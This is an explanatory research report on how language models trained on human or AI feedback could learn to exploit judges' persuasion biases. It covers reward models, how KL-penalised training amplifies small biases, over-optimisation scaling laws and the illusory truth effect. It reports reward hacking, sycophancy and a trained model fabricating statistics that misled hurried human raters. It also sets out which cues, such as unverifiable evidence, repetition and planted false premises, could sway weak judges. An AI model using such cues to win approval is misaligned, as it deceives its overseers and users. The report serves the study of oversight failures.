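# Which persuasion effects on human judges would a trained arguer learn to exploit?

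## What is a trained arguer, and whom does it have to convince?

A trained arguer is a language model whose training rewards it for convincing a judge. The judge can be a person, a statistical model fitted to people's choices, or another language model. Most chatbots have had some training of this kind, because developers use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that people like using. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how easy wording, a confident tone, length, and similar features of a message sway people's judgment, though they have no bearing on whether the message is right. A persuasion effect is a change in a judge's verdict caused by such a feature. If a judge is prone to one, training may teach the arguer to produce it.

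Suppose a judge has five minutes to answer a question about an article on open-access journals that is several thousand words long, too much to read properly in that time. The question is whether redirecting funds to such journals would improve publications overall or bring publishers more money. One answer correctly says it would improve publications and gives a plain one-line reason. The other says it would bring publishers more money and supports this with two quotations full of dollar figures. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) prints an answer very like the second, which a language model wrote after training on human preferences. The judges in that study had three minutes, and one of them commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." The researchers report that the model had fabricated the evidence.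 Even taken at face value, the figures describe gains to national economies, not to publishers.

### How a judgment becomes training

One such choice is a data point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a developer collects a great many of them, usually by showing people two answers and asking which is better. Asking a person about every new answer during training would cost too much. So the developer fits a reward model, a second network that reads a question and an answer and returns a single number. The usual fitting rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, set out in essentially this form:

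$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, $P$ is the probability that a person prefers A, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap in scores into a probability. Equal scores predict an even split, and if A's score is higher by 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. Fitting means adjusting the network until its predictions match the choices people made. After that, training needs no further human judgments. The arguer writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the arguer's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

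Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) can skip the fitted model and use a language model as the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They sampled the judge's verdict on each solution eight times and used the share of favourable verdicts as the reward, so six out of eight gave a reward of 0.75. They chose a judge that was smaller and weaker than the model in training because they expect developers to supervise new models with older ones.

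Wen and colleagues distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a person short of time thinks it is correct, and how the reward model scores it. Training acts only on the score. Reward hacking means raising the judge's score without getting better at the task the score is meant to measure. In the DeepMind experiment, the lone arguer's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Wen and colleagues found that reward hacking can also mislead people. They trained a model against votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two models. Its answers became barely more correct, but the human judges' false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose from 46.7% to 70.2%.

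### Three kinds of judge

The human judge is often a contractor. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models. A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), follows a former journalist who first wrote model answers with long checklists of what made them good, and then graded chatbot conversations for tone and instruction-following. Her second job began with 45 minutes' notice on a Sunday evening, and she worked until she had to sleep. Some supposedly human judgments may come partly from a model, since several contractors lost such work after using AI tools to do it, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026).

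A reward model learns whatever pattern those judgments contain. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that the labels record which answer won but not why. Any feature that tends to accompany winning can therefore raise an answer's score. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer had a list or similar structure, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. A reward model that reproduced this rate would, all else equal, score the structured answer about 0.64 higher. The arguer could then raise its score on any answer by using such structure, even where a list adds nothing.

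People shared the preference for lists when the researchers tested it directly, but jargon was different. In the training data, people had picked the jargon-heavy answer only 54.4% of the time. The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in jargon, such as "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" against a version about "hemodynamic homeostasis". On these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Averaged over five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the presence of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with a reward model's. The human judgments cover only 100 pairs per feature, with three votes each, so the figures are imprecise. Still, a bias can evidently grow between the raters and the reward model, and an arguer may learn habits that its original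 raters would mildly dislike. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still finds biases in state-of-the-art reward models.

The route is less direct when the judge is a language model. Such a model has usually been trained with RLHF, so it has absorbed some of what raters reward, along with the habits of the human text it first learned from. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three commercial models from 2024 and 2025 as judges. The models chose the sycophantic answer, the one that flatters or agrees with the user, in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. Written instructions do not reliably fix this. In *From Constitutions to Control*, a judge guided by principles that explicitly discourage sycophancy still made choices that rewarded it.

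*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that the training algorithm cannot invent these biases by itself. In its mathematical treatment, optimisation amplifies a bias in the reward but does not create one, and if the reward is fitted ideally, that bias reflects the raters' preferences. Real fitting is not ideal, as the jargon result suggests, but either way, predicting what an arguer will exploit means studying its judge.

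### Opinion, approval and verdict

"Persuasive" can mean that a message changed someone's opinion, that a rater liked it, or that it won a verdict on a question with a right answer. Most of the psychological evidence is about opinion. An experimenter gives people a message, such as an argument that everyone should sleep much less than eight hours a night, and then asks how far they agree. Ordinary RLHF is about approval. The rater picks the better answer, and may pick it for its tone or thoroughness without coming to believe anything new. When the judge gives a verdict, someone can check it against the right answer and count the judge's errors.

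A judge's approval and agreement do not always go together. In a 1981 experiment described below, students heard a recorded speech, reported how far they agreed with it, and rated the speaker's voice. The two ratings were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Voice quality is only a small part of approval, but the result is a reason not to infer one measure from another.

Judges' verdicts matter most in proposals to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a judge, or one proposes an answer and the other criticises it. In consultancy, the usual comparison, a single model argues to the judge without an opponent. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of consultancy. In the standard version, the experimenter assigns the model a side, right or wrong with equal probability, so a judge who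 always believes it scores 50%. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it chose, so a judge who simply defers to it can appear to have good judgment as long as the model is usually right. Debate is supposed to do better because an opponent has a reason to expose errors, but it works only if true arguments are systematically more likely to persuade the judge than false ones.

### Two routes to persuasion

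Psychology's standard explanation for why a careful person would accept the answer with the dollar figures comes from two research programmes of around 1980. Shelly Chaiken distinguished systematic processing, where people work through the arguments, from heuristic processing, where they rely on a simple rule such as "experts are usually right". Richard Petty and John Cacioppo made much the same distinction between a central route to persuasion, based on the merits of the arguments, and a peripheral route, based on cues. A cue is anything easily noticed that stands in for the merits, such as a confident manner, credentials or length.

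Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had 207 students read an interview with a university administrator who either praised undergraduates or insulted them. He then gave two or six arguments for his position. Students who expected to discuss the same topic at a later session shifted further toward his position after six arguments than after two, and his likability made no difference. Among students who expected to discuss a different topic, likability made a difference and the number of arguments did not.

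Petty and Cacioppo spotted a flaw in this design. The number of arguments is itself a cue, because six look like a lot even to someone who reads none of them. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) therefore kept the number at eight and varied the quality. In the study, 145 students heard a speech in favour of a compulsory final exam. The strong version offered data, such as reversed declines in test scores at other universities. The weak version offered arguments such as that a friend of the author's had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job. The speech supposedly came from either a high-school class or a national commission under a Princeton professor. The quality of the arguments mattered most to students who were told the exam might start the next year, while the source mattered most to those who were told it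 was ten years off.

Low stakes push people towards cues. Careful processing also takes enough knowledge and time (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2015), and paid raters can lack both. In a Guardian investigation from September 2025, reprinted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, one rater of Google's Gemini models said her time limit for reading, fact-checking and rating a response of about 500 words had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15. In late 2024, the contractor that employed Gemini raters reportedly told them not to skip prompts outside their expertise, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes Google's reply that raters' feedback helps it measure its systems but does not directly affect its models. If so, hurried ratings at Google help determine which model looks better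 but do not directly train the next one.

Raters' choices seem to depend somewhat on cues such as length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an estimate that a language model applying only the principle "prefer the longer answer" matched 57.1% of the human votes on Chatbot Arena. Longer answers are sometimes better, so not all of that agreement is bias.

The two-route picture has had a mixed record. A large replication project failed to reproduce one of its classic findings, that people who enjoy effortful thinking respond more to the quality of arguments. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then reproduced the finding with a revised protocol and 1,219 participants at nine sites, though the effect was much smaller than the original. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) doubted that there are two separate routes. This report can leave much of that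 dispute open, because the practical prediction depends only on cues counting for more when a judge has little time, knowledge or reason to care.

A more serious limit, for judging AI, is that motivating a judge to read carefully doesn't protect against invented evidence unless the judge can also check it. The strong speech in the 1981 experiment was strong because it contained statistics. Careful readers give weight to statistics, and the model in the open-access example supplied some.

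### How large and how consistent

An effect size measures how much a feature shifts judgments. One common measure, *d*, is the difference between two groups' average judgments divided by the typical spread of judgments. Another, *r*, is a correlation between −1 and 1. An *r* of 0.10 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.20 and counts as small. If half of all readers agree overall, an effect of this size means that 55% agree after reading the more persuasive version and 45% after reading the other.

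A prediction interval is the range in which the effect in a new, similar study should fall, usually with 95% probability. The more familiar confidence interval gives a range only for the average effect. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reports that stories persuade slightly better on average than messages without a story (*r* = 0.067), with a confidence interval above zero. The prediction interval runs from −0.107 to 0.237, so in the next study the story could easily do worse than the message without one.

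O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed 1,149 studies of 30 choices in how to write a persuasive message. The median effect was about 0.10, and the prediction intervals for 28 of the 30 choices included zero. Specifying the audience or the type of message hardly made the effects larger or more consistent. This is discouraging for someone writing a health leaflet, because no stylistic trick is both strong and dependable.

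Those intervals are wide partly because they pool different audiences, topics and messages. Unlike the leaflet writer, a trained arguer may face one unchanging judge thousands of times and get a score after every attempt. It can therefore earn reward from a feature that works only on that judge, with that sort of question. Nobody has to know in advance which feature it will be, though we can calculate how strong the bias must be for training to pick it up.

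A model can learn to exploit the judge without knowing or intending it. Suppose it writes two drafts and the one with invented figures scores higher. The algorithm makes the words of that draft a little more probable, and after many such updates the model invents figures more often. The algorithm does not record why the judge preferred them. Wen and colleagues call the result "U-Sophistry", with the U for "unintended", because they used ordinary training methods and did not instruct the model to mislead. They also tried a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to behave badly. On their own model, it did little better than guessing.

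## How strong must a judge's bias be before training exploits it?

A bias that decides only 56 comparisons in a hundred can become a trained habit, as long as it keeps pointing the same way. Strength is not the only thing that matters, though. Speaking faster may help a human persuader, but a model that writes text cannot do it. An effect is exploitable if it meets four conditions:

1. It favours the same feature of a message on average across many prompts. A habit that wins on one question and loses on the next earns nothing overall.
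2. The feature lies in what the model writes. A model chooses its words, but not its tone of voice and usually not its turn to speak.
3. The effect works within a text that the judge sees once. If it needs several exposures spread over days, a judge who reads once and decides will never feel it.
4. Using the feature costs less than earning the reward honestly. Where the model can easily find the right answer and the judge can easily recognise it, a trick adds little.

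### How training multiplies a preference

In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the log-odds that a person prefers the first: the natural logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out what ordinary RLHF then does with the scores. It looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

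$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this training. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models behave identically and grows as their behaviour diverges. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and because without the penalty the model may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

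The best model under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The term $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential comes from balancing the reward against the penalty. Moving a little probability from answer B to answer A raises the expected reward in proportion to $r_A - r_B$. It also raises the penalty in proportion to $\beta$ times the amount by which the log odds of A against B already exceed their starting value. The model can't improve further once these two effects cancel, which happens when the odds of A against B equal the starting odds multiplied by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$.

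The same rule works for a feature that many answers share. Suppose a confident opening sentence appears in a share $p$ of the starting model's answers and adds $b$ to an answer's score. If answers with and without it are otherwise equally good, its share after training, $p'$, satisfies

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{b/\beta}$$

A typical persuasion effect has an *r* of 0.10, or a *d* of about 0.20. If judgments of the two versions follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly drawn judgment of the favoured version is more favourable than one of the other version with probability $\Phi(0.20/\sqrt{2})$, or about 55.6%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The log-odds, and therefore the score gap $b$, are about 0.226. If the feature starts out in 5% of answers (odds of 1 to 19), training at $\beta = 1$ raises its share only to 6%. At $\beta = 0.1$, the odds grow by a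 factor of about 9.6 and the share rises to about 34%. At $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is about 92 and the share rises to about 83%.

We can also solve the formula for the score gap needed to take the feature from 5% of answers to half of them. That gap is $\beta \ln 19$, or about 0.29 at $\beta = 0.1$. A judge with that bias picks the answer with the feature in about 57% of comparisons, an effect of roughly *r* = 0.13. At $\beta = 0.05$, just under 54% is enough. With no penalty, any consistent preference would be enough in principle, because the feature would keep spreading until training ended.

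If $\beta = 1$ and a feature starts out in exactly half of the answers, the trained model would use it as often as people prefer it, 55.6% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that the two rates no longer match if the feature starts out in more or less than half of the answers, even if the reward is correct, and that replacing the KL divergence with another measure of drift does not fix this. Lower values of $\beta$ exaggerate the majority's preference, so the model can end up almost always using a feature that raters only slightly prefer.

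Training makes the model open confidently more often, but it doesn't make a confident opening more persuasive. A model that always opens confidently still wins only 55.6% of its comparisons with one that never does. To mislead a judge badly, an arguer would have to combine many such features. An arguer using ten, each worth 0.226, would win about 91% of comparisons if their effects added up. It is unclear whether they would, because combined attempts to change people's behaviour have sometimes done better than single ones and sometimes worse.

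### What the calculation assumes

The example treats a shift in opinion as a choice between two answers. That may not hold, because a trick may be more obvious when the answers are side by side. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest this as one reason why people liked jargon less in their controlled pairs, where it stood out, than in the original training data. The example also assumes that the reward model learns the raters' bias exactly. Their results suggest that it may learn a stronger one, in which case 34% is too low.

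Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum. The value of $\beta$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The figures therefore show how the quantities depend on each other and are not a forecast for any particular model.

The assumption that answers with and without the feature are otherwise equally good matters most under strong optimisation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* shows that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it correlates positively with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's answers. When the penalty $\beta$ is heavy, this is roughly a comparison of average scores with and without the behaviour. When it is light, a few answers with extremely high scores can dominate the comparison and even reverse the result. The scores being averaged are also log-odds rather than votes, so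 a feature that wins most comparisons narrowly but loses a few overwhelmingly can end up with a lower average score.

The formula multiplies the probability that the starting model already gives each answer, so training towards this optimum cannot introduce a feature that the starting model never produces. A feature that appears in one answer in 100,000 would reach only about one in 10,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. This protects judges from tricks that the starting model rarely or never uses, but gives little protection against confidence, lists or invented statistics, which a model trained on human writing produces from the start.

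Rarity also gives one way to quantify the fourth condition. Suppose the judge picks the right answer over a wrong one only 55.6% of the time, so that being correct helps an answer exactly as much as the confident opening does. If the starting model gets a hard question right in 1% of its attempts, training at $\beta = 0.1$ raises this to about 9%, while the confident opening goes from 5% to 34% because the starting model already used it more often. If the judge instead picks the right answer 80% of the time, the optimal policy is almost always correct. A small bias is therefore much more dangerous when the judge is weak and the question is hard.

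### How much data reveals the bias

A statistician who knew which feature to look for would need about 620 comparisons to detect a 55.6% preference for it, using the usual standard of an 80% chance of detection in a two-sided test at the 5% level. Exactly one answer in each of those comparisons must have the feature. If 5% of answers have it, fewer than one in ten random pairs qualify, so the dataset would need about 6,500 pairs.

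Detecting a bias is harder for a reward model, because it isn't told which feature to test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports experiments at OpenAI in which reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, regardless of model size. The study generated 100,000 comparisons, which is enough to distinguish a bias of this strength from sampling noise.

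A reward model can pick up a bias even from raters who choose sensibly. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives the example of a starting model that tends to sound confident when it is correct, which leads the reward model to favour confidence. This becomes a problem when the arguer learns to sound confident even when it is wrong.

Researchers have measured one bias in raters and put it into the formula. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether raters favour typical text, meaning text that is probable under a language model. It took 6,874 pairs of answers rated equally correct and compared each answer's helpfulness rating with its probability under a model not yet trained on human ratings. Raters tended to find the more typical answers more helpful. The weight on typicality, $\alpha$, was 0.57 with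 one such model and 0.65 with another.

If $\alpha$ times the log-probability of an answer is part of its score, the optimum raises the starting probabilities to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. Answers that were already common therefore become more common, which the researchers offer as one reason chatbots keep telling the same joke. The measured weights shouldn't be used directly as $\alpha$, because the researchers fitted them to the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

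### What the persuasion experiments offer an arguer

Of the 30 choices in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, the five in the table below come closest to what a trained arguer might vary. The last two columns apply the calculation above to their average effects, assuming a feature that initially appears in 5% of answers and $\beta = 0.1$.

| Choice | Mean *r* | 95% prediction interval | Comparisons won | Share after training |
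|---|---|---|---|---|
| More evidence rather than less | 0.225 | 0.040 to 0.395 | 62.8% | 91% |
| Strong rather than weak arguments | 0.190 | −0.084 to 0.437 | 60.8% | 81% |
| Naming the source of information | 0.072 | −0.112 to 0.251 | 54.1% | 21% |
| Intense rather than mild language | 0.018 | −0.195 to 0.230 | 51.0% | 7% |
| Two-sided rather than one-sided message | −0.002 | −0.277 to 0.273 | 49.9% | 5% |

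The amount of evidence is one of only two choices in the review whose prediction interval excludes zero. The other is disrupt-then-reframe, a sales technique in which the persuader says something slightly confusing and then immediately offers a reason to agree. It has the largest average effect of the 30 (*r* = 0.287), but that estimate comes from only 14 studies with 1,106 participants.

A judge is often right to give weight to extra evidence. But the comparison with the second row should worry anyone supervising an arguer. On average, adding evidence moved people about as much as improving the arguments did, and it did so more dependably. The two averages come from different sets of experiments, so which one is larger means little. But if a model finds extra evidence easier to write than a better argument, and the judge cannot check that evidence, adding evidence meets the fourth condition.

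Intense language and two-sidedness look useless by this measure, and knowing more about the situation rarely makes an effect dependable. When O'Keefe and Hoeken divided the studies by one characteristic of the message or audience, 90 of the 93 prediction intervals still included both positive and negative effects. When they divided the studies by two characteristics at once, 211 of 214 did. Picking the condition most favourable to each choice raised the average effect by a median of only 0.06.

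An experiment needs roughly 780 participants to reliably detect an effect of *r* = 0.10, but the studies in the review averaged about 244. Training can still pick up an effect this small because the algorithm adds up the same slight edge across a great many prompts.

### When an effect changes direction

A judge's bias is harder to exploit when it changes direction between prompts than when it is consistent but small. Suppose a feature raises the arguer's reward by 0.226 on half of all prompts and lowers it by 0.226 on the other half. Its average effect is zero, so an arguer that cannot tell the two halves apart gains nothing from using it. An arguer that can tell them apart should, at $\beta = 0.1$, use the feature in about 34% of answers where it helps and about 0.5% where it hurts. A study that measured only the average effect would miss this bias.

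The two-sided messages in the table have an average effect of practically zero, but individual effects vary widely. If the true effects follow a bell curve as wide as the prediction interval implies, their standard deviation is about 0.14 and their average size, ignoring direction, is about 0.11. An arguer that always knew whether to mention the other side might therefore gain about as much from that knowledge as a writer gains from the median choice in the review.

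That is an upper limit, and an arguer may not get near it. The audience and message characteristics researchers tried did little to predict the direction of an effect. Some of the variation may also come from the wording of particular messages, since experimenters often use a single message to represent a whole type. Knowing the audience doesn't reliably help either. Adapting messages to the readers' culture has a mean effect of 0.073, with a prediction interval from −0.223 to 0.357, and experiments with persuasive AI have measured only small gains from personalisation. However, a language model can respond to combinations of details anywhere in the prompt, including ones that no reviewer has coded.

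The direction of the bias does depend on the prompt when the judge is scoring agreement with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* used questions to which a user had added a wrong belief or an unfounded objection. For each question, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts.

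They then applied best-of-*n* selection, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As *n* grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it scored higher and rarer on the others. A context-sensitive arguer would behave the same way, but this is easier for best-of-*n* because it scores the candidates afresh for every prompt. A trained arguer has to learn to tell from the prompt alone when agreement will score higher.

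The example also shows that consistency depends on how we describe the feature. A model that supports a tax when talking to one user and opposes it when talking to another is consistently agreeing with its user, even though it doesn't consistently argue for either side. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* notes that raters can favour agreement on prompts that take opposite sides of the same issue. When later evidence shows an effect running in both directions, a simple rule of this kind might explain both.

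### What happens when training goes too far

Researchers knew that a model could overfit to its judge well before anyone measured it carefully. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Careful measurement was too expensive because tracking the true quality of a model's answers throughout training would take an enormous number of human judgments.

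Gao, Schulman and Hilton got round this by replacing the humans with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. Its scores counted as the truth. They used it to label comparisons, fitted smaller proxy reward models to those labels, and optimised against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. They call this over-optimisation. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas described the gold score well:

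$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - c\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - c \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ differ between the formulas and depend on the reward model. In the first formula, quality peaks at $d = a/2c$ and then declines. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it held when they tested it at $n$ = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more data reduced the damage. A larger arguer did not over-optimise more, since models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores after drifting about equally far. The KL penalty did not produce better answers for a given amount of drift. It worked much like stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. If this result holds more widely, a high $\beta$ limits how much of a judge's bias the arguer exploits but does not steer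 it towards better answers.

Random error alone cannot explain the fall in quality. If a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high scores still improves quality, though by less than the scores suggest. If quality and noise have equal variance, half of the apparent gain is real. For quality to fall, some of the highest-scoring answers must be worse. This can happen when an invented statistic impresses the judge, and training models to debate has exposed other weaknesses in their judges.

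Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the arguer directly on people's choices and found the same kind of curve. Smaller models, and models allowed to drift less from their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting the training objective for length did not cure over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, still describes reward hacking as "a structural instability" of training on stand-ins for what people want, and treats wordiness, agreement and fabricated reasoning as strategies that work together.

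The most recent measurements concern how far more data can help. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and fitted proxies to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory predicts that the best achievable improvement in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. The experiments fitted the predicted dependence on $M$ closely, although with the smallest proxy a plain logarithm did about as well. Taken literally, the formula implies that 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable improvement by only about 40%. It also implies that a developer should let the model drift further only in proportion to the logarithm of the data, because beyond that point the arguer has used up what the comparisons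 can teach it about quality.

In all the gold-model experiments, however, the gold model is right by definition. They measure how far an arguer can exploit the difference between a proxy and its judge, and more comparisons narrow that difference. They cannot detect an arguer exploiting the judge's own bias, because its success would count as an improvement. Aouad and colleagues added random disagreement, which changed about a third of the labels, but random disagreement averages out, unlike a shared preference for confident answers. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model would learn that preference exactly, and the amplification formula would apply in full.

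## Does a claim seem truer when it is easy to read or has been repeated?

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before, even in a list of trivia that gave no reason to believe it. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. A language model can easily repeat a claim, so it could exploit a judge with this bias. However, researchers usually produce the effect with two separate encounters, and it may not arise when a claim is repeated within a single answer.

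### From ease to truth

The usual explanation is processing fluency, the felt ease of reading or understanding a message. People read a sentence more easily the second time. They notice the ease but not its cause, take it as a sign that the claim is familiar, and take familiarity as a sign that it is true. The last step has some basis, since speakers mostly try to tell the truth and having heard a claim is therefore some evidence for it.

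Mikell and Powell (2025), in *Illusory implications*, list other sources of ease. Clear type makes a statement easier to see, rhyme makes it easier to take in, and having just thought about a topic makes statements about it easier to understand. If ease makes claims seem truer, all of these should have that effect. Ease can also reflect real merit. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. Readers go wrong when they attribute ease to a claim's merit but it came from the colour of the print or from having seen the same sentence an hour earlier.

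Fluency probably isn't the whole explanation. Mikell and Powell describe an experiment in which people read statements and later rated contradictions of them. People responded to the contradictions faster than to new statements, which suggests that the contradictions were easier to process, but rated them as less true than the new statements. A rival account, referential theory, fits this result better. It proposes that a statement seems true when memory already contains coherent links between the things the statement mentions. Reading a statement strengthens such links, and a later contradiction clashes with them.

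Mikell and Powell tested whether the effect of reading a statement spreads to its consequences. They ran three preregistered experiments, recording their plans before collecting data, with 1,020 participants in total. One premise was "No U.S. astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion in 1986", which is false and conflicts with the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia disintegrated over Texas in 2003. Reading such premises shifted people's ratings of statements that followed from them or conflicted with them, even though the setting made clear that the premises might be false. An arguer might therefore gain from including a false premise in an early paragraph, even without repeating it.

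### How much repetition adds

*That's just like, your opinion, man* describes the first demonstration, in 1977, that repetition makes claims seem truer. Participants judged a set of true and false statements, then judged further sets two and four weeks later. The later sets mixed repeated statements with new ones. Participants rated the repeated statements as truer, whether they were true or false.

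In most later experiments, participants first read statements that they are unlikely to know to be true or false, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals". After an interval, they rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. The effect is the difference between the average ratings of the old and new statements.

In 2010, Dechêne and others combined 51 such studies and estimated an effect of between about *d* = 0.4 and 0.5, depending on the method. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, set out to update that estimate but concluded that a valid meta-analysis of the whole literature was not possible, because too few studies reported the data it required. An effect size depends on the spread of the ratings, which 23 of the 51 studies did not report, so Dechêne's team had used a figure from the others.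 Henderson and colleagues catalogued the literature instead and found that 96% of the studies reported a statistically significant effect, which suggests that studies without one often went unpublished.

In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) nevertheless pooled 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, which often happens when studies that find no effect go unpublished. After correcting for this, they estimated an average effect of *g* = 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44, though the correction works less well when studies differ as much as these do. (Hedges' *g* is *d* with an adjustment for small samples.) They also had to fill in missing figures, including 136 standard deviations, but even extreme assumptions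 about these moved the average only to 0.35 or 0.44.

A *g* of 0.37 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.18, close to the average gain from strong rather than weak arguments in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review. The outcomes differ, though, because most of the persuasion experiments measured responses to a whole message, while these participants rated isolated statements that they mostly had no way to check.

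The effect also varies more than its narrow confidence interval suggests. The variation that Ye and colleagues estimated within and between studies implies a 95% prediction interval from roughly −0.5 to 1.3. Some of that spread is predictable, because the pool includes experiments that told participants which statements were false. The table gives the average effect under conditions relevant to a judge's work, without adjusting for other differences between the studies.

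| Condition | Average effect (*g*) | 95% confidence interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First task: only read or listen | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| First task: something unrelated to truth | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 | 213 |
| First task: judge the truth | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| Test immediately afterwards | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 | 135 |
| Test later the same day | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.43 | 138 |
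| Test within the week | 0.36 | 0.21 to 0.50 | 47 |
| Test after more than a week | 0.25 | 0.06 to 0.44 | 41 |
| General warning before the first reading | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 | 163 |
| No such warning | 0.44 | 0.32 to 0.57 | 41 |
| Sign that this statement is false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |
| Same wording both times | 0.36 | 0.29 to 0.44 | 350 |
| Same meaning in different words | 0.63 | 0.35 to 0.91 | 16 |

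In the pooled data, the time between first seeing a claim and judging it when it is repeated makes no clear difference to the repetition effect. *The Trajectory of Truth* varied the delay, testing people immediately and after a day, a week and a month, and the effect shrank as the delay grew. Either way, an arguer doesn't have to wait for the effect to build up.

A general warning that some statements might be false made no reliable difference, whether it came before the first reading or before the test. But when participants learned at first exposure that a particular statement was false, they later rated it as less true than a new one. The kind of information seems to matter. A bare label did nothing (*g* = 0.04), while a correction at the end of the first phase strongly reversed the effect (*g* = −1.12), though these averages come from only five and seven effect sizes, respectively. Telling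 judges that arguers sometimes mislead would probably help much less than telling them which claim is wrong.

Ye and colleagues excluded studies that showed a statement more than once before the test, so their average is for a single repetition. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* tested up to 27 exposures. Perceived truth kept rising, roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, and the second exposure added the most. An arguer would therefore get most of the benefit of repetition by saying something twice. Many more repetitions may reduce credibility. In *Wiederholung und Wahrheit*, a German study of election slogans, Koch and Zerback saw signs that a slogan's credibility first rose and then fell with repetition.

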